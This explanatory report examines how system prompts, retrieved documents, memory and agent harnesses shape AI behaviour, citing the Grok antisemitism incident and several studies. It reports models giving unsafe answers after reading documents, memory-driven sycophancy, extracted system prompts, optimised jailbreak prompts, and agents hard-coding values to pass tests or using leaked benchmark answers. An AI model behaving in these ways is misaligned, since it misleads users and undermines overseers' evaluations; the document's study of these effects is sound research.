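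A model's readiness to follow such instructions is a property of the model, because it depends on how $p_\theta$ responds to a certain kind of context. The eleven lines contain no request to praise Hitler, so a model could follow all of them reasonably and still refuse to praise him. xAI wrote that the lines led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances". To the extent that those values came from training, the training had not made them firm enough to hold when Grok was instructed to match someone's tone.

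thezvi was very confident that the public "politically incorrect" line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected further training of the model. This was a judgement from experience, made before xAI disclosed the other lines. Futurism relays a claim from a person who had worked with Grok models that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the version on X seemed to lack basic controls usually added after pretraining. That sounds like a defence of the model, but developers build many such controls by further training, which makes them part of the weights.

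Musk's own explanations varied. On 9 July he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a model's disposition. PC Gamer reports that he then blamed "a system prompt regression". On 12 July, the day of xAI's statement, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He may have meant Grok's political slant in general, but even then the remark is hard to reconcile with a cause that was independent of the model.

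Outsiders could read the bot's posts, compare it with the private assistant and look up its published prompt, but they could not see the appended lines until xAI disclosed them. Before then, people who inspected the published prompt disagreed about the cause. One user thought the prompt had not changed and blamed retrieval, while others blamed the weekend's edits to it. Outsiders also lacked test results. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. In July, members of the US Congress asked xAI whether its tests before the release had shown any warning signs (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI says that it normally tests each new model alone and then again inside the bot, with the system prompt and tools. It did not explain why these tests missed the upstream change.

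### Publishing the system prompt

The lawmakers also asked about an earlier promise. In May 2025 the bot had brought up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated posts, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The company promised that nobody could change the prompt without review and began publishing its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* recounts. Reviewing prompt edits is sensible, but it may not catch a code change that restores an old prompt.

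One argument for publishing system prompts is that users otherwise blame or credit the wrong thing. Neumann and colleagues point out that people may take a behaviour for a trait of the model when it comes from a line in the prompt, which a company can change in seconds. (They wrongly attribute the July posts to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for May.) Publishing prompts with their history lets people see such changes. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares two versions and shows a long new section against reproducing lyrics. The section appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. A user whose request for a chorus fails can now learn that an instruction is the cause, and guess at the reason for it.

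Companies that keep prompts secret can argue that publication helps attackers get around the rules, gives away proprietary methods, or makes injected instructions easier to write. These are real drawbacks, but prompts leak even when companies keep them secret. Neumann and colleagues assembled 1,309 system prompts, 1,277 of them from community collections on GitHub, many of which contain prompts extracted from closed products. A determined attacker can read these collections too. Secrecy probably hides prompts from ordinary users more than from attackers, and it leaves researchers with copies they cannot fully trust.

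Large companies differ in which prompts they publish. xAI has a public repository of prompts for the assistant and the bot on X. Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude chat apps since August 2024, but only in part. According to its *System prompts*, as it stood in late November 2026, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions used in chats with web search, or the prompts for Claude Code, the product harmed by the 25-word limit in April.

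OpenAI and Google publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no transparency about the system prompts of frontier systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. In April 2026 Willison, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, still called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, a count that leaves out xAI. OpenAI relies instead on its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, the company promised further transparency when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, for example through system messages. It has also committed never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. Because these messages are not public, a reader can hold OpenAI to its promises only if a breach comes to light some other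 way.

### What US agencies may ask for

Federal buyers have some leverage that ordinary users lack. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. System prompts, including those of a reseller or integrator, belong to a second, "enhanced" level, which an agency may request if its planned use calls for more information. The memo excludes national security systems and lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

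The Department of Energy's own contract clause, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), goes a little further. It requires a contractor to provide, on request, information "sufficient to describe" the system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. A description could leave out the exact wording, which was what mattered with Grok. The contractor must also give advance notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation. This requirement does not name system prompts, and a company cannot give advance notice of an accidental change. The requirement that agencies be able to log and audit interactions may be more useful for an investigation.

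All this information goes to the agency, not to the public. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

### What users want to see

Neumann and colleagues analysed their collection of prompts to find out what companies and hobbyists put in them. They coded 41 prompts by hand, then used a language model to find themes in the whole set. They identified seven topics, including the AI's role, its communication style, safety and response quality. They then showed 109 survey participants real examples from each topic and asked about benefits, risks, disclosure and control.

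Only 12% of participants had been fully unaware that system prompts exist. Some 68% definitely wanted transparency and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as medical or legal advice, making up the headline figure of 89%. Given a list of general objections to disclosure, 73% accepted security risks as valid, 57% accepted misuse, and 40% accepted political weaponisation.

They agreed less on what to disclose. The complete prompt was the most popular format, with 27% of choices overall, followed by a summary with 23%. In a settings menu, 47% chose the complete prompt, but in a new chat more people preferred a summary. About 79% wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restriction.

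The sample was small, and nine in ten participants used AI at least weekly, so the percentages may not hold for the general public. The survey also explained system prompts before asking about them, and participants could favour transparency without giving anything up. The results are decent evidence that frequent users who know about system prompts do not find the security argument decisive, but they do not show how many would read one.

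### What a published prompt leaves out

Reading Grok's public prompt on 8 July would not have explained its behaviour, because the hostile posts were in the threads and the appended instructions came from a code path. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* found no trace of the line about offending the politically correct in the published history, although xAI had been publishing prompts since May. xAI updated the repository by hand, so it showed what staff had chosen to upload, which was not necessarily what the model received.

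Even an accurate published prompt omits search results, stored memories and the instructions that come with tools. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its ability to end a conversation, the answer included rules that are not in the published prompt. According to the answer, separate blocks for tools, memory and web search follow the core text.

Asking the model can help find such gaps, but its answer is weak evidence of what it is running. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, obtained what looked like its system prompt. Willison noted that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt for regular Grok 4. The same loop that led Grok to give itself a surname could therefore give an investigator the wrong prompt.

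Willison suggested that xAI make the repository update automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. Prompts would then be published without delay and without anyone choosing whether to publish them, but the repository could still miss text that other code adds later. A complete copy of the context behind each reply would show all the text the model received. For a public bot on X, most of that context is already public, so xAI could attach it to the reply with little loss of privacy, which would also expose hidden instructions in users' posts. For a private assistant, the copy would contain the user's messages, files and stored memories, so the company could safely share it only with that user or with an auditor who has permission to see it.

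## Retrieval and memory experiments: how added text changes a model's answers

Grok's answer about its surname came from a web search, which shows that retrieved text can change an answer. One incident isn't enough to measure how often this happens or how large the effect is, so researchers keep a model's weights fixed, ask it the same questions with and without the added text, and count the differences. In 2025, one group did this with retrieved documents and another with people's own conversation histories.

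### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) at the financial data company Bloomberg tested whether having a model answer only from checked documents keeps the dangerous things it learned in training out of its answers. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding search results to a language model's context.) They gave eleven models 5,592 harmful questions that a model should refuse. Each model answered every question in three settings: without documents, with five paragraphs from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those, and with the same paragraphs and permission to use its own knowledge too. A classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

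Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers when they were given documents. The share of unsafe answers from Meta's Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The model gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Allowing it to use its own knowledge made almost no difference.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, which could explain the unsafe answers. The researchers therefore had two models check the paragraphs: Llama Guard 2, the classifier that had labelled the answers, and Llama-3-70B, one of the eleven models in the test. They counted a set of five paragraphs as harmful if it contained at least one that both models flagged. Only 5.3% of the sets were harmful. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

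| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents are much worse, but they are rare. For Llama-3-8B the two kinds combine as

$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 7.5\% + 1.7\% = 9.2\%$$

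so more than four fifths of its unsafe answers followed harmless documents. Even a perfect filter on the documents would leave most of the increase in place.

The effect of added documents still depends heavily on the model. Harmless documents barely changed the safety of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Zephyr, which its developers trained without safety alignment, was about as unsafe with harmless documents as with none. Gemma-7B seems to have become safer, but An and colleagues call this deceptive. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, usually because it wrongly concluded that the information wasn't there.

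Safety tests without documents can also overstate a danger. The researchers optimised attack prompts against Llama-3-8B alone, then added documents, and most of the prompts stopped working.

### Why harmless text might have this effect

Write $q$ for the question, $D$ for the documents, and $i$ and $i'$ for the instructions without and with documents. The experiment compares

$$p_\theta(y \mid i, q) \quad \text{and} \quad p_\theta(y \mid i', D, q)$$

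The weights $\theta$ are the same on both sides, so any shift in the distribution must come from the added text or the changed instruction. It is harder to explain why the distribution shifts towards unsafe answers.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed harmless documents. In some, the model had put innocent information to a harmful use. In others, it had added dangerous knowledge of its own, although its instructions were to use only the documents. They suspect a gap in safety training, which teaches models to refuse questions asked without documents but hardly covers summarising documents. On this view, a relevant document makes the topic look acceptable, and once the model has started to answer, it tries to be as helpful as possible. They didn't test this directly by training a model on refusals with documents present. When they varied the number of documents,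 they found that a single paragraph could change a model's behaviour and that more paragraphs tended to make it worse.

Adding paragraphs to the context increases both its length and the amount of on-topic text. To separate these effects, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) gave five small open models random harmless articles, on-topic articles that lacked the answer, or articles that included one with the answer. Models gave the fewest unsafe answers with random articles, fewer even than with no articles, so length alone is not the cause. The rate with random articles was low partly because models replied that the documents lacked the information, which counts as a safe answer but is a weak safeguard. Models gave the most unsafe answers when the articles included one with the answer. On-topic articles without the answer clearly raised the rate for Qwen-2.5 and slightly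 raised it for Phi-4, while the other three models stayed near or below their baselines.

The Bloomberg finding about harmless documents therefore holds for some models but not others. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a broader effect with web pages. Most of the eight open models tested gave more unsafe answers when shown on-topic pages, even pages that warned against the behaviour, but not when shown off-topic pages. Six closed models also gave less safe answers, though the change was less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet.

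The Bloomberg percentages are for models from 2023 and 2024, and neither follow-up includes the flagship models of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them the benchmark's questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Researchers inside the companies are better placed to run this test.

### Two weeks of conversation

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Most tests of it use a fresh conversation, but people often ask for advice in a chat that already contains a lot about them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at US colleges spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they normally would. They sent an average of 90 queries each, and the average conversation was 34,416 tokens long.

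The researchers then used these conversations as context for ten new requests for advice. They adapted the requests from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases where the community had decided that the poster was. An answer counted as sycophantic if it neither said nor suggested that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

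Five models answered with no context, with unrelated synthetic chats of the same length, with a participant's real history, and with a memory profile, which was a short description of the participant that a model wrote from that history. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with real history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
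| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from being the least sycophantic of the five models to siding with the user in about three-quarters of its answers. GPT 5.1's results show that such a shift is avoidable. The result for Llama 4 Scout is less reliable than the others because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of real histories for which the model produced gibberish.

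The synthetic chats contained nothing about any participant, yet they raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. For these models, some of the effect seems to come from merely having a long conversation in the context. In the retrieval experiments, however, random text reduced unsafe answers, so a developer can't assume that extra context pushes every behaviour the same way. The researchers also found no significant link between how well a model understood a person's personality and how much it flattered them.

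The results differed for political explanations. Participants rated how closely an explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale, and adding their history made no significant difference on average. Ratings rose only where the model could infer the participant's politics. For each extra point of accuracy in that inference, measured on a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

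This study doesn't show why a short profile had more effect than the whole conversation it came from. The profile arrived with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the facts about the user. Their design can't separate the two, just as the engineers in the refund example couldn't separate the stored note from the instruction to honour it. The researchers also built the memory themselves, because the companies' memory features are not available through their APIs.

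### Memories that leave out the correction

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and separated the text from the instructions around it. The researchers simulated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception. They fed each conversation to one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS or Zep, which extract short notes for later use. A model then answered a multiple-choice question on which the misconception pointed to a wrong option. Among the questions the model answered correctly with no context, the researchers counted how many answers switched to that option.

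For GPT-5.2, the rate on moral questions was 5.7% with the full conversation in the context, 18.1% with Zep's notes and 41.2% with Mem0's. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, depending on the memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. Mem0's notes on a moral question averaged only 47 tokens, so a couple of sentences were enough to cause the switch.

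The researchers then swapped the text and the prompt separately. These are the rates on moral questions:

| | Minimal prompt | Memory system's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

The notes and the memory prompt each increase sycophancy, but their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The prompt raises sycophancy by 8.8 points with the full conversation and by only 3.5 with the notes.

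The notes cause more sycophancy than the conversation does because they tend to record what the user said and omit the assistant's correction. When the simulated assistant argued with the user, Mem0's sycophancy rate on moral questions hardly changed (43.7% to 42.1%), while Zep's fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user conceded the point, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, since the user's words now included the correction. Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of both speakers cut its usual rate from 41.0% to 12.8% and slightly improved factual recall on a separate test. Most of this sycophancy came from a part that developers can redesign without changing the model.

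*PersistBench* (2026) reports that switching memories off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models it tested, but left a failure rate of about 30%. The benchmark's judge still had access to the memories, so it may have marked some chance agreement as sycophancy.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were tested with different kinds of added text, so these results don't show that the newer model is worse. The students' profiles held general facts about a person and did not sway GPT-5.1's answers. Mem0's notes, which did sway GPT-5.2's answers, contained a false belief that bore directly on the question.

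### Whether a citation shows where an answer came from

Products that search the web often put citations beside their claims. A reader can open the page and check that it agrees with the claim, in which case the citation supports the answer. Whether the page caused the answer is a separate question. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) defines a faithful citation as one whose document had a genuine causal influence on the statement. For a passage $d$ in the context $c$, one way to test this is to compare

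$$p_\theta(y \mid c) \quad \text{and} \quad p_\theta(y \mid c \setminus d)$$

where $c \setminus d$ is the same context with the passage removed. A model may know from its training that Heath Ledger played the Joker, write this down, and then cite whichever passage agrees. That citation is correct, but it isn't faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily added text can make a model cite a different passage. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 500 questions from each of four collections, using five retrieved passages and ending every sentence with one citation. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from an answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had originally cited an article about Heath Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays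 the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article was still in the context.

Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims in two collections based on Wikipedia, 9.1% in a third, and 2.9% in a collection based on web pages. Chance can't explain these moves, because the researchers had turned off random sampling and an unaltered context gave the same answer again. They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and found that these agents cited no more faithfully than the original model. However, the sample was too small to detect an improvement of less than about 7 percentage points.

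A moved citation shows that a few matching words can determine which source the model cites. The original article may still have influenced the answer, and a citation that doesn't move may still be unfaithful. The model is small, so the rates may differ in a large commercial product.

*ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example of the more direct test, which removes one document at a time. The question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the right sources. Yet removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations, while removing one of the cited documents had little effect. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Removing the cited document may also have had little effect only because another document implied the same fact, a limitation of ablation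 that also applied to the refund example.

Most readers need a source that supports the answer, such as a page confirming who played the Joker. Retrieval supplies one, which a model answering from its weights cannot do. Retrieval also makes correct answers more likely. On harmless questions, the five models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested got 4% to 10% right without documents and 82% to 92% right when given a document containing the answer. When distracting documents were mixed in, they got only 20% to 33% right, so the benefit depends heavily on the quality of the search.

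An accurate citation can mislead someone tracing an error, because the cited text may not have caused the answer. Suppose the shop's assistant cites the current returns policy but grants the refund because of an old stored note. An engineer who follows the citation will look in the wrong place. Users of commercial products can rarely rerun the model on an edited context to find the real cause.

### What users can see and change in a system's memory

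ChatGPT's memory started in April 2024 as a feature that, according to OpenAI, let users ask ChatGPT to remember something for future chats. Since April 2025 it has also drawn more widely on earlier conversations. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process that picks out useful information from a user's chat history.

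Users request few of the memories that ChatGPT saves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories and found that only 4% came from an explicit request to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and found that the system had made 95% of them without a command from the user. It contrasts this with OpenAI's assurance that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". The contrast is a little unfair, since OpenAI's documentation also explained that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. Still, users who assume that memory contains only what they asked ChatGPT to save will have a poor idea of what is in it.

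Users can view and delete saved memories. Removing a fact completely takes more effort, because it may also appear in the memory summary, regular or archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, so a misunderstanding may remain in the system's memory after the user deletes the chat where it began. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

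In May 2026 OpenAI made it easier to find out when a memory had affected a ChatGPT answer. It added "memory sources", a button under a personalised answer that lists the saved memories, files or past chats used to produce it. Users can then delete or correct anything out of date. Jain and colleagues had recommended showing which remembered details informed each response, and the feature partly does this. But VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's warning that the list "may not show every factor that shaped an answer". The list also disappears when a user shares the conversation, which protects the user's privacy but prevents the recipient from seeing which memories contributed to the answer.

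Some users want this kind of information. In interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), five participants wanted to see what an assistant stores about them or where the information in an answer comes from. One wanted the assistant to show when a stored fact was shaping an answer, and why. Another thought they might be more willing to use an assistant if they could see which parts of their data it would save.

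People also use memory because it saves them from repeating themselves, and it has become more reliable. According to OpenAI figures reported by Windows Report, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These figures don't measure whether the resulting advice is sound. Bensal and colleagues found evidence that remembered information can improve answers. When the simulated user's belief was correct, they gave the model the earlier conversation or notes from it. Among questions the model had first got wrong, this corrected 72% to 87% of its answers to moral questions and 38% to 43% of its answers to science questions.

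A user who suspects that memory is distorting an answer can run a small version of the same experiment if the product lets them turn memory off. They would ask the same question, such as "Was I wrong?", several times with memory on and several times with it off, because two answers can differ by chance. Each attempt needs a new chat so that earlier answers don't become part of the context.

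## One model in several harnesses: what agent benchmarks measure

Companies usually publish benchmark scores under a model's name, but every score also depends on the software that ran the model. The effect was already large in 2024, when Zaharia and colleagues collected examples from systems much simpler than today's agents. For one programming problem, Google's AlphaCode 2 sampled up to a million candidate programs and then filtered them. Microsoft's Medprompt chained several calls to GPT-4 and beat the model's ordinary accuracy on medical exams by 9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemini scored 83.7% and GPT-4 86.4% when each prompt contained five worked examples. In its launch post, Google reported 90.04% for Gemini, obtained by calling the model 32 times per question and taking the most common answer if enough of the 32 agreed. This moved Gemini from below GPT-4's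 score to above it with no change to Gemini's weights.

An agent takes many steps and uses tools, so its harness has more ways to affect the score. Researchers run the same model on the same tasks in several harnesses (many say "scaffolds") to find out how much of a measured ability belongs to the model.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), a team led from Princeton, treated the harness as a separate variable in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They evaluated nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web navigation, science and customer service. The models made 21,730 attempts at tasks, which cost about $40,000 in total. On some benchmarks, the team ran the same models in two harnesses.

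One of these was SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 real problems from open-source software projects. The team compared SWE-Agent, a harness made for such work, with a "generalist" harness they had written for many benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% ($1,790) | 42% ($478) |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% ($259) | 6% ($87) |
| GPT-5 | 46% ($163) | 12% ($58) |
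| o3 | 46% ($483) | 0% ($586) |

The small o4-mini ties with Claude Opus 4.1 at 54% in SWE-Agent, but scores only 6% in the generalist harness, 36 points behind Opus. Chance can't explain a drop that large on 50 tasks. A general weakness of the harness can't explain it either, because o4-mini scored 58% with it on GAIA, a set of research questions. This harness probably suited Claude models much better than the others for repairing code.

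A specialised harness does not always outperform a generalist one. On GAIA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning effort scored 64% in the generalist harness and 36% in one designed for research.

Costs varied even more than scores. On Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, switching Claude Sonnet 4 from the SeeAct harness to Browser-Use raised the cost from $246 to $1,577. The score rose by 3.3 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the leaderboard's results come from single runs because the team could not afford to repeat them.

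### What the logs showed

The team also used a language model to search the agents' logs for shortcuts and failures, and checked samples of its findings by hand. In eight cases, an agent working on web research tasks came across the benchmark's answer, either in the published dataset or in a scientific paper. Some of these agents noticed the answer and continued without using it. On other benchmarks, agents wrote plausible values into the code to pass a test.

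Very different failures also received the same score. An agent that leaks a user's credit card details gets zero, the same as one that declines to answer. In simulated flight bookings, agents paid with the wrong card or upgraded flights that the customer wanted to keep in economy.

Some faults lay outside the model. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The official harness for the airline benchmark included examples from the benchmark's own test set, so the team threw out all the results from that harness after spending about $1,000 on them. The model was supposed to stay the same, but one hosting company replaced the weights of DeepSeek R1 with a newer version without changing the name customers used to call it.

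Internet access can distort a score in the same way. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

### Three results for Claude Opus 4.5

Researchers have compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in another harness on at least three sets of tasks, and the results are inconsistent.

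The largest difference was on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce the results of 45 scientific papers from their code and data. The leaderboard's team first reported 42%, using their own harness, CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how, days later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed them a harness based on Claude Code in which the model scored 78% at roughly half the cost. Correcting grading errors and dropping one impossible task then raised the score to 95%. Many of those errors had gone unnoticed because earlier agents weren't good enough to reach them.

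On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, the gain was smaller. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports scores of 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no significant gain from using Claude Code or OpenAI's coding product, Codex, instead of its own very simple harness. It compared them by the model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead of the simple harness in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex, running GPT-5, came out ahead in 14.5%.

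METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex did no better because companies design them for people who check in on the work, whereas its tasks run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more "if you want", though nobody was there to reply. METR also considered whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the result.

The leaderboard's team offers two possible reasons for the jump on CORE-Bench. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered this one. Tuning seems an incomplete explanation, since it should also have produced some gain on METR's tasks, and the older Sonnet 4 gained 14 points on CORE-Bench too. But the two sets of tasks differ too much to rule tuning out.

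### How much of a difference is chance?

*What Does a Harness Buy?* compared harness changes with reruns to separate the effect of a harness from chance. The study tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool. On 45 hard programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Across all seven models, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of these tasks, the same as a rerun, while changing the model altered 26%.

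Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, with eight models and 54 benchmarks. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. This ratio depends on the models and harnesses compared. Their models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and they tried each one in only two harnesses. A buyer choosing between two leading models faces a much smaller gap between them.

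For *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, ranged from 66.5 to 73.1. The tenth model, the small Qwen3.8-27B, had a gap of 39.2 points. Models with higher average scores generally varied less (a rank correlation of −0.76), although each combination ran only once, so some of the variation is chance.

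### When the harness matters

The largest effects tend to occur when a harness interferes with the model's work. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. This happened in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. A model that writes shorter replies would not have this problem. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

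The harness also matters when it determines whether the model gets information it needs, as retrieval did in the previous section. It matters little when a capable model can run commands, has enough tokens and gets a chance to correct its mistakes. Most good coding harnesses now provide all of these, which would explain why Opus 5.5 did equally well in three of them.

A benchmark's overall score can hide some of the harness's effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a harness can change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. It also finds that the harness matters more on some benchmarks than on others, so a small effect in programming is weak evidence about its effect in other areas, such as customer service.

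### How an average misleads

Suppose two models each run in two harnesses and get the following scores. The numbers are invented.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 40 | 66 | 53 |
| Average | 50 | 58 | 54 |

Model A scores 20 points higher than the other model in Harness 1 and 16 points lower in Harness 2, so users of either harness won't see its average lead of 2 points. A company that chooses the model and the harness with the better averages would get a system that scores 50, when it could have had one that scores 66.

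The averages fail because the two choices interact. Yao and colleagues measure this with a residual,

$$I_{mh} = \bar{Q}_{mh} - \bar{Q}_{m\cdot} - \bar{Q}_{\cdot h} + \bar{Q}_{\cdot\cdot}$$

which takes the score of model $m$ in harness $h$, subtracts the model's average and the harness's average, and adds back the overall average. For Model B in Harness 2 it is $66 - 53 - 58 + 54 = 9$. All four residuals are 9 or −9, while each model's average is only 1 point from the overall average.

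*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores into parts for the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. Here the sums of squares are 4 for the model, 64 for the harness and 324 for the interaction, out of 392. The study's "harness share" includes the interaction, which makes it $388/392$, or 99%. The interaction could just as well be counted with the model, whose share would then be $328/392$, or 84%. These shares add up to far more than 100% because both include the interaction, as with the note and the instruction in the refund example. When the interaction is this strong, the model has no single share of the variation.

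The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows a similar pattern. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 42.3% to 36.7% in SeeAct but lost by 32.0% to 40.0% in Browser-Use. These gaps are about 1.4 and 2 standard errors, so the reversal is probably real. On CORE-Bench, the older Opus 4.1 led Opus 4.5 by 51% to 42% in CORE-Agent. In Claude Code, Opus 4.1 trailed by 42% to 78%, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. The first gap is only four papers and could be chance, but the second is sixteen.

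### What a pre-release test covers

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks. The result applies to the model as tested, with a particular harness, set of tools and token budget. Suppose a company added safeguards to any model scoring above 60% on a test like CORE-Bench. Opus 4.5 would have scored well below that threshold in CORE-Agent and passed it days later in Claude Code, with the same weights. Smaller changes can also affect results, and one line in Claude Code's system prompt caused a 3% drop.

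Tests of whether a model obeys rules have the same limitation. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open models in five harnesses on 156 cases in a simulated bank. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly varied only from 87.3% to 92.1% across the harnesses. But one Qwen model ranked first of the four, with 93.6% correct, when a second copy of it reviewed each action, and last, with 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's policies. The evidence that harness effects differ between models is suggestive ($p = 0.07$), and the models are of moderate size. Huyut also cites a study by Gringras in which the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety, but that study used question-answering tests, in which a harness has less to do than in a bank's payment system.

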